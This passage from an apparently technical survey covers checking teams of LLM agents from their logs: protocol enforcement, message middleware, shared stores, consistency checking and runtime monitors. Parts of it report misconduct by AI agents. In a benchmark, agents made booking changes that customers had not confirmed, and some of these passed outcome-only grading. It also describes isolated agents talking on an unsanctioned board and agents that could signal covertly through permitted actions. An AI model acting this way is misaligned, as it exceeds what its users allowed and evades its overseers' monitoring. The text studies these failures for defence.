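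*Verifying Asynchronous Interactions via Communicating Session Automata* (Lange and Yoshida, 2019) calls a system "$k$-exhaustive" if every send that it can reach with at most $k$ messages in each channel is possible within that limit. This $k$ is unrelated to the number of logs an examiner can see. Each program in a $k$-exhaustive system behaves the same under any larger limit. The theory excludes programs that can choose between sending and receiving in the same state, so it does not cover the two agents that exchange batches of ten messages, whose behaviour did change when the channels grew.

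### Withholding tools from the model

ZipperGen runs each local program as ordinary code and calls the model only inside actions. In many other systems, the model picks the next tool, and the only safeguard is an instruction in its prompt. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that enforces such instructions by changing which tools it shows the model.

With the Concordat library, a developer declares which protocol states each tool is legal in and which state follows its use. On every turn, the library offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state, and it rejects a call to any other tool before the call has any effect. The model can request a human decision but cannot make that decision itself.

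Developers can also extend an existing agent, and Concordat checks that the extension does not bypass the original protocol. For example, a refund agent might have to verify the customer's identity, propose a refund and wait for approval. If a developer adds an "instant refund" tool that goes straight to the final state, the extended agent fails the check. The library explores every sequence of actions the extended agent could take, ignores the new actions, and tests whether the original protocol allows the remaining sequence.

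Sikaroudi evaluated the library on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an agent. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before the agent changes a booking. The Concordat agent could use database-writing tools only if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". With cooperative customers, neither this agent nor the standard one broke the rule. Sikaroudi then had the customers refuse to confirm the first time and tell the agent to "just do it".

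| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Unconfirmed changes | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 50 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 26 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros were certain in advance, because Sikaroudi used the same definition of a "yes" to control the tools and to count violations. The informative results are that the standard agent often broke the rule under pressure and that the differences in tasks passed were not statistically significant. In the first Haiku run under pressure, the standard agent broke the rule in 13 tasks. The benchmark gave 8 of them full marks because the database ended up in the expected state, so an examiner who looked only at outcomes would have missed those violations.

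The keyword test is crude enough to accept "yes, but not that one", and a single "yes" makes every writing tool available until the customer's next message. The library also governs only one agent's session. Sikaroudi suggests, as a future extension, deriving the protocols of several agents from a global one.

### Checking messages between negotiating agents

Another option is to check messages in transit between agents. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) designed middleware that does this on top of the Agent2Agent protocol. Each negotiation has a schema that lists the permitted message types and sets rules, for instance that turn numbers increase by one and the deadline never changes. The middleware logs everything. If a message breaks a hard rule, the middleware returns it to the sender. If a message is legal but suspicious, such as an offer worse for its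 sender than the last one, the middleware adds a warning and passes it on.

In Albayaydh and Zhao's main experiment, two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued a different good twice as highly as the other good, so an even split achieved only 75% of the best possible total value. They ran 30 trials per condition with two small Llama models.

| Model | Condition | Agreement reached | Average efficiency | Standard deviation |
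|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema only | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema and middleware | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Schema only | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Schema and middleware | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The middleware barely changed average efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that outcomes varied less with it for both models, but the evidence is stronger for the smaller one. The variance there fell by more than two-thirds, which is unlikely to be chance, whereas the small drop for Llama 4 Scout could easily be chance with 30 trials per condition. In a further task, three agents had to divide up five jobs. They agreed in only one of 24 trials, which Albayaydh and Zhao attribute partly to a flaw in their setup.

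They also ran an auction in which bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 trials, and Llama 3.1's in only one. The bidder who valued the item most won every time. Message checks cannot detect whether a bid is truthful, because a bid of 85 is as valid as a bid of 90 and the true value appears only in the bidder's private instructions.

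When two agents negotiate, the middleware observes the whole conversation. An auction also has rules that span several channels, such as the rule that no bidder may see another's bid before the close. A checker on one channel could not enforce that rule alone, so the middleware has to cover every channel.

### Communication outside the protocol

All these guarantees cover only declared messages. The main objection is that LLM agents can often affect each other in other ways, for instance by editing a shared file.

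In a medical example from Bollig and colleagues, two models assess a patient's notes and then exchange verdicts until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. Their first assessments are independent because no message passes between them beforehand. But if both models can use the same scratch file, the second may copy the first's assessment. The team would then report one opinion as two, even though every log would still be correct.

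Undeclared access can also let events happen out of order. If a workflow requires a human's approval before an agent makes a payment, the projection preserves that order, but it does not stop another agent from making the same payment during an action that was supposed to do something else. Deadlock can also occur if two actions each wait for a file that the other has locked. The theorem does not rule this out because it assumes that actions return.

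Concordat reduces the problem because a model cannot call a tool that the library withholds. How much this helps depends on the remaining tools. If one of them can run arbitrary commands, the model may still be able to do most of what the withheld tools do. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge a related gap in the negotiation middleware, which can't detect manipulation in natural language as long as the message fits the schema.

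Local checks are still useful despite this objection. A log that departs from its agent's program still proves a violation, and declared messages still follow the declared order. But to conclude from correct logs that the agents' joint behaviour is correct, the designer has to show that the agents can influence each other only through declared messages. Isolation can ensure this for agents with a few narrow tools. For agents that need a common file system or database, the designer has to treat the shared store as a separate process and every read and write as a message.

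## Agents that act through a shared environment

Agents can share a database, a web page or a physical space such as a warehouse, as well as files. Before anyone can check such a team from its logs, the designer has to decide what counts as an event in the environment and which logs record it.

### How a write differs from a message

A write to a file has no named recipient, unlike a message, which its recipient receives exactly once in a complete run. Any number of agents may read the written value, or none, and a later write can erase it before any agent reads it.

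Suppose agent $A$ writes 5 to a file, $B$ overwrites it with 7, and $C$ then reads 7. $C$'s log would be the same if $A$ had never written anything. If $C$ did not read the file, the agents' logs would be the same whichever write came last, so they would not show what the file contains. If $A$ and $B$ had both written 5, $C$'s log would not show whose value it read.

An examiner can reconstruct a run from the agents' pooled logs if the agents only exchange messages. If they share a file, the examiner also needs a log from that file.

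### The store as a process

One way to include such a log in the model is to treat the file or database as another process. A write becomes a message from the agent to the store, which the store may confirm. A read becomes a request and a reply containing the value. The model still covers values that nobody reads, because the store received them, and values that are overwritten, because they remain in the store's log. The log has to list the operations, since a copy of the file's current contents shows only their end result.

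If the store is treated as one of the $n$ processes, runs are ordinary message sequence charts. The definition of $k$-testability still applies, testing larger groups of processes never does worse, and the logs of all $n$ processes are enough to test the specification. The undecidability theorems also apply, provided the store may send any messages the specification assigns to it. In the two-process proof with Post's tiles, for example, process 2 could be a web service that answers each request with a varying number of messages.

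Most stores are simpler and send one reply to each request, which the agent waits for before doing anything else. If agents communicate only through such stores, two short arguments, which do not come from the literature, settle the question for single logs.

If there is only one store, every specification is 1-testable, provided that the agents' private steps, such as calls to a language model, do not count as events. The store's log contains every request and reply. Each agent alternates between sending a request and receiving a reply, so the store's log determines every agent's log. A forbidden run therefore cannot have the same store log as an allowed one.

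With several stores, a specification may not be 1-testable. The power plant example is not, even if its stores confirm every update. But an algorithm can decide whether a regular specification is 1-testable. An agent never has more than one request open, and a store never replies before it has received a request, so no channel in an implied run holds more than one message. The algorithm can therefore explore all the joint states of the projected programs. This argument does not extend to groups of two or more logs, because a group observation may leave out the store that synchronized two agents, so that case needs a new proof.

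The designer must also choose between one process for a whole database and one for each file or table. A single process puts all accesses in one order, even when they concern unrelated files, so the chart may contain causal paths along which no information passed. Separate processes avoid this but divide the evidence among several logs.

Causal tags work with a shared store only if a transport layer at the store updates its records at every request and attaches a tag to every reply, and an ordinary file does neither. Agents could write their tags into the file along with the values, but a later write would erase both the earlier value and its tag.

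### Shared atomic events

The alternative is to treat an access as a single event that belongs to the agent and the store at once, so that nothing is ever in transit. This is how asynchronous multi-agent systems work. In the definition that Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, use, each agent is a finite automaton with its own set of events, and these sets may overlap. If $\text{Agent}(e)$ is the set of agents that have the event $e$, the system can move from the global state $q$ to $q'$ by $e$ exactly when

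$$T_i(q_i,e)=q'_i \ \text{ for every } i\in\text{Agent}(e), \qquad q'_i=q_i \ \text{ for every other } i,$$

where $T_i$ is agent $i$'s transition function. All the participants have to be ready, and everyone else stays as they are. A file can be one of these automata, with a separate event for each value that an agent can read or write.

*SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) includes a variant in which every synchronised action involves the environment and all agents able to perform that action. A change to a public notice board could work this way. The environment's log then records everything that happened except the agents' private actions, as the log of a single store does.

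Modelling changes to several agents as one atomic event can make a system look safer than it is. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (Adobbati and Mikulski, 2025) compares two models of trains that share a tunnel. In the first, a train enters and the controller changes from green to red in a single event, and the train's exit and the change back to green are also a single event. In the second, each participant changes only its own state, after reading the state of the others. The controller gives permission when it detects a train waiting and withdraws it when it detects that the train has left.

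The trains stay apart in both models. In the model with separate reads, however, a fast train can leave the tunnel, come back and enter again before the controller detects that it left. This run violates any specification that requires a new permission for every entry. The train's log shows two ordinary entries and the controller's log shows one ordinary permission, so an examiner needs both logs to find the violation. The violation cannot occur if events are atomic, so a designer who wrongly assumes atomicity would not look for it.

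When a train reads the controller's state, no event occurs at the controller either, so the controller's log does not record who read it. Adobbati and Mikulski show how to translate each kind of model into an equivalent one of the other kind. After a translation, the designer should recheck which logs contain which events, because $k$-testability depends on that.

*Analysing Multi-Agent Systems using 1-safe Petri Nets* (2023) points out that an action in an agent's own program may never be possible in the joint system, because the other participants are never ready for it. An examiner should therefore compare each log with the allowed joint runs rather than with the agent's program alone.

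The table shows how the main results apply to the two ways of modelling a store.

| Result | Store exchanges messages | Shared atomic events |
|---|---|---|
| All logs together fix the run; larger groups never do worse | Holds | Holds |
| 1-testability of regular specifications | Undecidable in general; decidable if agents use only stores that send one reply per request | Decidable, as for handshakes |
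| $k$-testability for groups of two or more | Undecidable in general; needs a new proof if agents use only such stores | Undecidable in general; needs a new proof if every event joins one agent and one store |

The undecidability proof by Bhateja and colleagues for larger groups does not work for atomic events, because it requires numbers to accumulate in a channel. The result in the table relies on the later construction with four processes and handshakes. Each pair of those processes interacts directly, so the construction does not cover agents that interact only with stores.

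A designer can also mix the two approaches. Mukund and colleagues' charts for synchronised phases contain both ordinary messages and events located on several processes at once. These joint events carry no data, so a designer modelling reads and writes this way would have to add the values.

### When nobody can observe the environment

At the power plant, the two stores' logs reveal the accident and the two clients' logs do not, so the number $k$ alone does not describe what an examiner can find out. Bhateja and colleagues define implied runs for any family of groups, which makes it possible to leave the environment out. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of agents, without the stores and other environment processes, and let

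$$\mathcal{T}_k^{\mathcal{A}} = \{P \subseteq \mathcal{A} : |P| = k\}.$$

A specification is $k$-testable from the agents' logs if it allows every run that it $\mathcal{T}_k^{\mathcal{A}}$-implies. Larger groups of agents still never do worse, by the same proof as before. But there may no longer be any $k$ that works. The power plant fails even at $k = 2$, which already includes every agent. When the examiner can read all the agents' logs together, the specification is testable exactly if, for all runs $M$ and $M'$,

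$$M \in L \ \text{ and } \ M'{\upharpoonright}\mathcal{A} = M{\upharpoonright}\mathcal{A} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M' \in L.$$

In other words, the specification has to allow everything that the environment could do without any agent's log changing.

This condition is stricter than necessary if the examiner trusts the stores to work correctly, because $M'$ may be a run in which a store returns a wrong value. With trustworthy stores, replies can make up for the missing logs. Suppose each store at the power plant answers every update with the new amount, starting from 10:

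| Replies from UR and NA | Inc-first run | Double-first run | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Client 1, after "inc" | 11, 11 | 21, 21 | 11, 21 |
| To Client 2, after "double" | 22, 22 | 20, 20 | 22, 20 |

Either client's log alone is now enough to prove the accident. A later inspection could also reveal it, but only if nobody had reset the amounts first.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether the agents' pooled logs are enough to verify their joint behaviour, even given an exact finite model of what the environment can do. This follows from Tripakis's theorem on joint observability, with the agents as the observers and the environment as the system they observe.

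### Which logs to ask for first

An examiner who cannot get everything should first ask for the logs of the shared stores. These logs record the order in which different agents' writes took effect, which the agents' own logs may not show. If a rule connects several stores, the examiner should ask for all of their logs from the same run. If one store handles all the communication and answers every request, its log alone may be enough.

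The next logs to request are those of agents that use more than one store. Each store's log shows the sequence of accesses within that store, but only the agent's log shows whether the agent consulted the budget before or after it placed an order in another database.

Some stores record writes but not reads. Their logs can prove that two updates happened in the wrong order, but not that an agent acted on an outdated value, so the examiner also needs the logs of the agents that read the value. A store's log is also less useful if all the agents share one account, because it does not show which agent made each request. A physical space may have no log at all unless someone installs a sensor, which the designer can treat as another process.

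This order of priority depends on the rule. The earlier example of three senders with private partners has no shared store, and the examiner has to read a log from every pair.

### A claim that local checks are enough

*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) presents a framework for agents that coordinate only through shared memory. An ontology lists the types of entity that the memory may contain and the constraints on them. Each agent may read and write only its own part of the ontology, called its slice, and keeps a local copy of it. When an agent changes something, the framework validates the update against the ontology and notifies the agents whose slices contain the affected entities. Those agents then fetch the update and revalidate it. The paper's central claim for examiners is that they can verify the safety of the whole system one slice at a time.

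A safety property is any rule that a run can break in finitely many steps. By the theorem in the main text, if the slices together cover the ontology and every agent's execution satisfies a given safety property over the ontology, then the whole system satisfies it too. This seems to contradict the power plant example, where the slices for UR and NA together cover everything and each amount looks correct on its own.

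The proof in the appendix resolves the contradiction by covering only rules that mention nothing outside a single slice. An agent with that slice can see all the relevant entities, so checking the rule never requires combining slices. The result extends to a list of such rules, each within some agent's slice. It covers the rule that UR and NA must be equal only if some agent's slice contains both, and the rule about an even number of 1s only if a slice contains all the bits.

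Zaichyk also makes three assumptions about updates:

- Every update is valid and affects only its author's slice.
- Every relevant update eventually reaches every agent whose slice it concerns.
- Agents merge each update exactly once, in the order in which the updates were committed.

The last assumption excludes implied runs even within one slice. Suppose two agents share a machine that they must never hold at the same time. Both slices contain both agents' claims. Agent 1 takes the machine, and Agent 2 takes it too because it has not yet learned that Agent 1 has it. Both then release it.

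| Record | Order of updates | Overlap visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Global order | 1 takes, 2 takes, 1 releases, 2 releases | Yes |
| Agent 1's log, if news arrives late | 1 takes, 1 releases, 2 takes, 2 releases | No |
| Agent 2's log, if news arrives late | 2 takes, 2 releases, 1 takes, 1 releases | No |

Both logs are correct, even though the agents broke the rule. If the agents had merged the updates in the global order, both logs would show the overlap. Under the assumption, each agent therefore has an accurate, though possibly delayed, copy of its part of a single shared record.

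A team has to do some work to satisfy this assumption, because the reference architecture does not order updates and an agent commits a change locally before it notifies the others. Zaichyk suggests ordering updates by timestamp, or merging them in the style of conflict-free replicated data types, whose copies end up identical even if updates arrive in different orders. Identical copies would not help in this example, because the final state is the same whether or not the agents overlapped. With timestamps, an agent could detect the overlap afterwards by reordering its log, but to prevent it, the agent would have to wait for any earlier updates before committing its own.

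The probabilistic version of the theorem is weaker still. Under it, if every agent's execution satisfies the property with probability at least $p$, so does the whole system. This is false when the property is a list of rules spread over several slices. For example, if two independent rules in different slices each hold with probability 0.9, both hold with probability 0.81.

Zaichyk tested the framework in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with 250 agents that followed simple scripts. The system processed 11,325 updates and accepted no invalid ones, but the only invalid proposals were three that Zaichyk injected. In these correctness tests, the 200 relay and rescue agents could see all seven kinds of information in the ontology, so the results provide little evidence about rules that no single agent can check.

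The test also checked local copies in only one direction, from each agent's memory to the global memory. Verifying safety slice by slice requires the opposite check, that every violation in the global memory appears in some agent's log. In the machine-sharing example, Agent 1 might see only states that had occurred, such as "Agent 1 holds the machine" and "nobody holds it", and still miss the overlap.

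### Channels missing from the specification

Every specification is $n$-testable, but $n$ counts only the processes in the designer's model. If agents can also communicate through something outside that model, the logs of all $n$ processes may not be enough to check the specification.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Even the datasets that OpenAI gave the investigators were missing a small part of this communication.

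A log of an agent's tool calls and file accesses is more useful for detecting the use of an undeclared store than a log of its messages to other agents. If the log lists every call and access, using the store adds an event that no allowed run contains, so that log alone proves a violation. A log that lists only messages may show nothing wrong.

Agents can also pass information through actions that the specification allows, such as the order in which they open permitted files. The run itself may then be allowed, with nothing wrong even in the full set of logs. The agents instead violate the requirement to act independently, which concerns how their choices vary together over many runs. Checking $k$-testability does not test for independence, because $k$-testability concerns whether each individual run is allowed.

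Undeclared channels can also make test results misleading. For example, a lock file may prevent the accident at the power plant while both clients run on one test computer. If the operator moves the clients to separate computers without a shared disk, the lock no longer works and the accident becomes possible, even though neither client's program has changed.

One cautious approach is to assume that anything might change the data an agent reads. Adobbati and Mikulski do this by completing the model of a single agent so that its external variables can change arbitrarily, one at a time. Any rule that holds in the completed model holds regardless of what else writes to those variables. In the train example, the completed model guarantees that a train enters only after reading that it has permission, but not that the two trains are never in the tunnel together, because something might switch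 on both permissions.

This method makes the model larger and allows fewer rules to be proved. The controller has three states and reads four yes-or-no variables, so its completed model has $3 \cdot 2^4 = 48$ states. The method also covers only variables that the designer knows the agent reads. If an agent can run arbitrary commands, the designer may be unable to list those variables, and would have to restrict the agent's access before the method could guarantee anything.

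## Checking reads and writes of shared data

Suppose agents $A$ and $B$ share two variables, $x$ and $y$, which both start at 0. $A$ writes $x = 1$ and then reads $y$. $B$ writes $y = 1$ and then reads $x$. Both reads return 0.

Each log is plausible on its own. $A$ would read 0 if it finished before $B$ started, and $B$ would read 0 if it finished before $A$ started. But no single order of the four operations explains both logs. $A$'s read returned 0, so it came before $B$'s write, and $B$'s read returned 0, so it came before $A$'s write. Each agent also wrote before it read, which gives

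$$A \text{ writes } x \;\to\; A \text{ reads } y \;\to\; B \text{ writes } y \;\to\; B \text{ reads } x \;\to\; A \text{ writes } x.$$

$A$'s write would have to come before itself. Real systems can still produce this outcome, for example if each agent works on its own copy of the data and its changes reach the other copy late.

Unlike pooled message logs, pooled logs of reads and writes may not determine the run, because they don't show the order in which the writes took effect. The examiner has to search for an order that would explain all the logs, and can reject the run only if there is none.

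### Three definitions of consistency

The shared store's consistency model determines which orders of operations can explain the observed reads and writes. A run is sequentially consistent if all its operations can be put in one order that preserves each agent's own sequence and in which every read of a variable returns the latest value written to it, or its initial value if there is no earlier write. Linearizability also requires this order to respect real time, so an operation that finished before another began must come before it.

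*On Verifying Causal Consistency* (Bouajjani, Enea and colleagues, 2016) defines causal consistency using a causal order $co$, a partial order that includes the order of each agent's own operations. A run is causally consistent if, for some choice of $co$, the examiner can arrange each operation and everything before it in $co$ into a sequence that respects $co$ and in which the operation would return the value it actually returned. Different operations may use different sequences, so causal consistency does not require a single sequence for the whole run.

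| Run, with all variables starting at 0 | Linearizable | Sequentially consistent | Causally consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ writes $x=1$. Later, $B$ reads $x=1$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $A$ writes $x=1$. Later, $B$ reads $x=0$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| $A$ writes $x=1$ and reads $y=0$; $B$ writes $y=1$ and reads $x=0$ | No | No | Yes |
| $A$ writes $x=1$, then $y=1$; $B$ reads $y=1$, then writes $x=2$; $C$ reads $x=2$, then $x=1$ | No | No | No |

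In the second run, sequential consistency lets the examiner place $B$'s read before $A$'s write. The two logs would be the same if $B$ had read first, so without a common clock the examiner can't tell from the logs that the run breaks linearizability.

The last run comes from Bouajjani and colleagues. $B$ reads what $A$ wrote to $y$, so $A$'s earlier write to $x$ causally precedes $B$'s write to $x$. $C$ reads the newer value of $x$ before the older one, which no causal order allows.

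Causal consistency still allows the apparent order of two concurrent writes to change between reads. If $A$ writes $x=1$ while $B$ writes $x=2$, $B$ may then read 1 and afterwards 2. Bouajjani and colleagues note that this behaviour suits systems that apply changes provisionally and may roll them back. They also study two stricter versions of causal consistency that forbid it.

### Checking a single run

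Two logs of 50 operations each can interleave in about $10^{29}$ ways, too many to try one by one. In *Testing Shared Memories* (1997), Gibbons and Korach proved that checking one run is NP-complete for both sequential consistency and linearizability, as *Verifying PRAM Consistency over Read/Write Traces of Data Replicas* (2013) reports, so no efficient method is likely to work in general. For sequential consistency, checking remains NP-complete even if the number of agents is fixed, according to *A Framework for Consistency Algorithms* (2020).

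The logs leave two things open: which write supplied the value of each read, and in what order the writes to each variable took effect. Knowing only one of these is not enough for sequential consistency:

- If no two writes to a variable have the same value, each read identifies its write. But Gibbons and Korach proved that the problem stays NP-complete even when the examiner knows which write each read took its value from.
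- If only one agent writes to each variable, that agent's log gives the order of the writes. *Complexity of Consistency Testing for the Release-Acquire Semantics* (2026) reports that the problem is still NP-hard, because several writes may have produced the value that a read returned.

Version numbers supply both. Suppose the store numbers the writes to each variable and returns the number with every read and every confirmation of a write. The examiner can then draw a graph of the operations with these arrows:

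1. from each operation to the same agent's next operation;
2. from the write of each version to the write of the next version;
3. from the write of each version to every read of it;
4. from every read of a version to the write of the next version.

If the arrows form no cycle, any order that follows them is consistent with all the logs, because every read falls between the write of its version and the next write. If they do form a cycle, no order is consistent with both the logs and the version numbers. Finding a cycle takes time proportional to the size of the graph, however many agents there are. In the opening example, $A$ read version 0 of $y$ and $B$ read version 0 of $x$, so the four operations form a cycle.

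Unique values still help when the team is small. The examiner can keep a position in each log and allow a write to a variable only after every read of that variable's current value is done. The positions then determine everything about the past that affects the rest of the check. With a fixed number of agents, the examiner has only polynomially many combinations of positions to explore.

Bouajjani and colleagues prove that checking whether one run is causally consistent is NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time for any number of agents if each value is written to a variable at most once. It is then clear which write each read got its value from, and every violation contains one of a finite number of "bad patterns" that a computer can search for. The examiner doesn't need to know the order of unrelated writes, because causal consistency lets different agents see them in different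 orders.

A team can make its values unique by having each agent add its name and a counter to everything it writes. This matters most for short entries such as "done", which many agents may write.

### Verifying every run of a store

A designer may want to know whether a store can ever produce an inconsistent run. Alur, McMillan and Peled proved in 1996 that this question is undecidable for sequential consistency. *Verifying Sequential Consistency on Shared-Memory Multiprocessors by Model Checking* notes that it remains undecidable even when the numbers of processors, memory locations and data values are fixed.

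Bouajjani and colleagues prove that causal consistency is also undecidable, even for ordinary reads and writes. This is surprising because linearizability is a stronger condition and is decidable in the same setting. The results differ because linearizability lets only operations that overlap in time change places, which limits the reordering when the number of agents is fixed. Causal consistency keeps each agent's own operations in sequence but lets an agent apply another agent's write long after it happened.

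One of their proofs reduces Post's correspondence problem to a question about interleaving: given a finite automaton, are there two words, over separate alphabets, such that the automaton rejects every interleaving of their letters? The reduction shows that no algorithm can answer this for every automaton. They then build a system in which one site performs the letters of the first word and another performs those of the second, with the automaton as the specification. The system has an inconsistent run exactly when such words exist.

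The question becomes decidable for a large class of data-independent stores, which handle every value in the same way. Relabelling the values so that every write has a different one doesn't change how such a store behaves, so the designer only has to consider runs with unique values. Bouajjani and colleagues show that five different values are enough, and reduce the rest of the problem to Petri nets. A plain key-value store is usually data-independent, but a shared memory in which a language model merges or summarises the entries is not.

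### Monitors that may be slow or crash

The checks so far assume that someone can collect the logs. Monitors that run alongside the system may have to reach a verdict without waiting for one another, because a monitor that seems slow may have crashed.

*Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) traces this problem to Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers, who studied a system whose state does not change while the monitors examine it. Each monitor receives a sample of that state, communicates with the others through shared memory, and gives a verdict. Some properties cannot be verified if the only verdicts are "true" and "false". Later work assigned every property an "alternation number" $k$ and showed that $k+1$ verdicts are always enough.

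If the system keeps running, more verdicts no longer solve the problem. Castañeda and Rodríguez prove that such monitors can decide only properties that don't depend on the real-time order of operations. Their proof compares two runs:

1. In the first run, one process writes a new value, and then another process reads it.
2. In the second, the read returns the new value before the write begins.

The monitors do nothing between the two operations, and each process observes only its own operation. Every monitor therefore has the same information in both runs and must give the same verdicts, although only the first run is linearizable. Giving the monitors more powerful shared-memory operations doesn't help.

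The same argument rules out sequential consistency as Castañeda and Rodríguez define it, because they require every initial part of a run to be consistent. In the second run, the read returns the new value before any agent has written it. But an examiner who reads the logs after both operations have finished would find nothing wrong.

In earlier work, Castañeda and Rodríguez found a way around this for linearizability. They modify the system so that its responses carry timestamps. The monitors may report a violation even when the current run is correct, but only if they can produce another run that the system could perform and that breaks linearizability. A reported violation therefore always proves that the system is faulty.

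Timestamps raise the question of when to take them. Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026), in *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, prove that no monitor can recover the real-time order exactly, because it can't make a record at the very instant when an operation begins or ends. Suppose the monitor records the start a little early and the end a little late:

| Where the monitor records | True times of $A$ and $B$ | Recorded times | Result |
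|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the operation | 10–20 and 21–30 | 9–22 and 20–31 | Misses that $A$ finished before $B$ began |
| Inside the operation | 10–20 and 19–30 | 11–18 and 20–29 | Wrongly reports that $A$ finished before $B$ began |

Recording timestamps outside the operations can miss a true precedence but never produces a false one, so a linearizability check may miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Recording them inside the operations captures every true precedence but can add false ones, so the check may raise a false alarm but never misses a violation. Rodríguez and colleagues tested three ways of generating the timestamps and found that the choice didn't affect these guarantees.

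The vector clocks that agents use to track causal pasts can't replace these timestamps. If $A$ finishes before $B$ begins but no information passes between them, their vector clocks show no order.

### Outdated reads in teams of LLM agents

A language model may take seconds or minutes between reading shared data and acting on it. In an example from Khan's paper of June 2026, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts to prepare a flight booking. While it prepares the booking, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books a flight for the 14th.

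Khan describes five such faults, which he calls "anomalies", and lists what a record of each operation must contain to reveal them.

| Anomaly | What happens | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Someone changes a value after an agent reads it and before the agent commits its work | Values read and written, and the times of the read and the commit |
| Phantom tool | A tool disappears between an agent's decision to use it and the commit | The planned tool, and the tools available at both times |
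| Causal cascade | An operation survives although it relied on one that was later cancelled | Which operations it relied on, and which were cancelled |
| Tool-effect reordering | The effects of several tool calls happen in a different order from the calls | Both orders |
| Split view | Two agents read different values from different copies of the same data | The copy that served each read |

Stale generation has a precise definition. Suppose operation $i$ reads an item and operation $j$, by a different agent, writes to it. The anomaly occurs if

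$$\text{read}_i < \text{commit}_j < \text{commit}_i$$

and the value that $i$ read differs from the value that $j$ wrote. Times here are positions in one log of all commits. That log is what makes the check easy, because the detector only has to compare pairs of operations instead of searching for an order. A team that keeps only separate agent logs doesn't have these times.

The flight booking is an anomaly under this definition, yet it satisfies even linearizability. The booking operation overlapped with the change of date, so an order that puts the booking first explains everything. The booking is a fault only if the specification requires agents to act on current data. Conversely, if every read returns the store's current contents and the detector finds no stale generation, the order of the commits explains all the reads.

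### What Khan proved

Khan wrote detectors for all the anomalies except split view, which he left out of his main model because that model has only one copy of the data. He used Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, to prove that each detector reports exactly the patterns in its formal specification.

For causal cascades, however, the specification is only an approximation. The detector flags any read of a value that no recorded write produced, so it can raise a false alarm when an agent reads an initial value that nobody logged. It can also miss a cascade if a surviving operation had already written the same value, although Khan argues that every cascade leaves a read the detector would flag. Giving every write a unique value would prevent these misses.

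He also proved that two methods prevent stale generation. With locking, an agent must reserve the data before it reads. With serializable snapshot isolation, the store checks when the agent commits whether anything it read has changed, and if so, the agent must start again. Separate proofs cover methods for preventing the other anomalies. The development has 274 proof obligations. It relies on Verus, two assumptions about how the proofs encode data, and three unproved assumptions about the software locks.

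### Experiments

Khan ran 100 GPT-4o sessions for each combination of method and task, using three kinds of task. The table gives the share of sessions with stale generation. In this experiment, the snapshot method did not run the check on operations that wrote nothing.

| Task | No protection | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and review a document | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan and execute | 0% | 0% | 0% |
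| Triage a support ticket | 33% | 0% | 3% |

The 100% was certain in advance, because both agents had to read the document before either wrote to it. The remaining 3% came from an agent that read an old ticket and passed the work on without writing anything, so the store never checked its read.

Locking increased the cost of the triage task by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens in one task and added no clear overhead elsewhere. In a stress test with heavy competition for the same data, each restart added about as much to the cost as one extra model response.

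How often the anomaly occurs outside such tests is less clear. In six scenarios modelled on published templates, Khan found stale generation in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 sessions without one. He also converted 600 of the 1,242 traces in MAST-Data, a public collection of multi-agent runs, and found no cases. Few of those traces contained the necessary pattern of shared reads and writes, so they provide little evidence about teams that do share data.

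An outdated read doesn't always change what an agent does. Khan gave agents the up-to-date value and compared their decisions. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33, but the editor's did not change in any of 100. A raw count of anomalies therefore overstates the number of harmful ones.

To test causal cascades, Khan had a supervisor agent decide whether to withdraw a plan that a second agent had already carried out. Supervisors withdrew the plan in 120 of 600 sessions. The unprotected system kept the result in all 120, while the protected system cancelled it each time. This difference follows from the design, because the second agent always read the plan and the protected system cancels everything that depends on a withdrawn operation.

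### Faults that the records may miss

An ordinary transcript may omit what the detector needs. Khan found an example in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. LangGraph runs the tool calls from one model response at the same time. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps, ending with opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o mini requested several steps at once in all 30 trials, and their effects happened out of order in 22. In some trials, the system sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

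The transcript always listed the results in the order of the requests, so an examiner reading it would have found nothing wrong. Running the calls one at a time removed the fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 never triggered it, because it requested one step at a time. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so the figure of 22 in 30 is not an estimate of how often the fault occurs in practice.

Other faults do not clearly fit any of the definitions. Four agents added notes to a shared memory in Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, and later writes erased 18 of their 24 additions. Khan does not count this as stale generation, since Letta shows each agent the current contents before every model call. That argument is not fully convincing, because a write that erases another agent's addition must have started from an older copy, whether the model or Letta's own software read it. If the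 software read it, the detector would catch the fault only if the records included that read.

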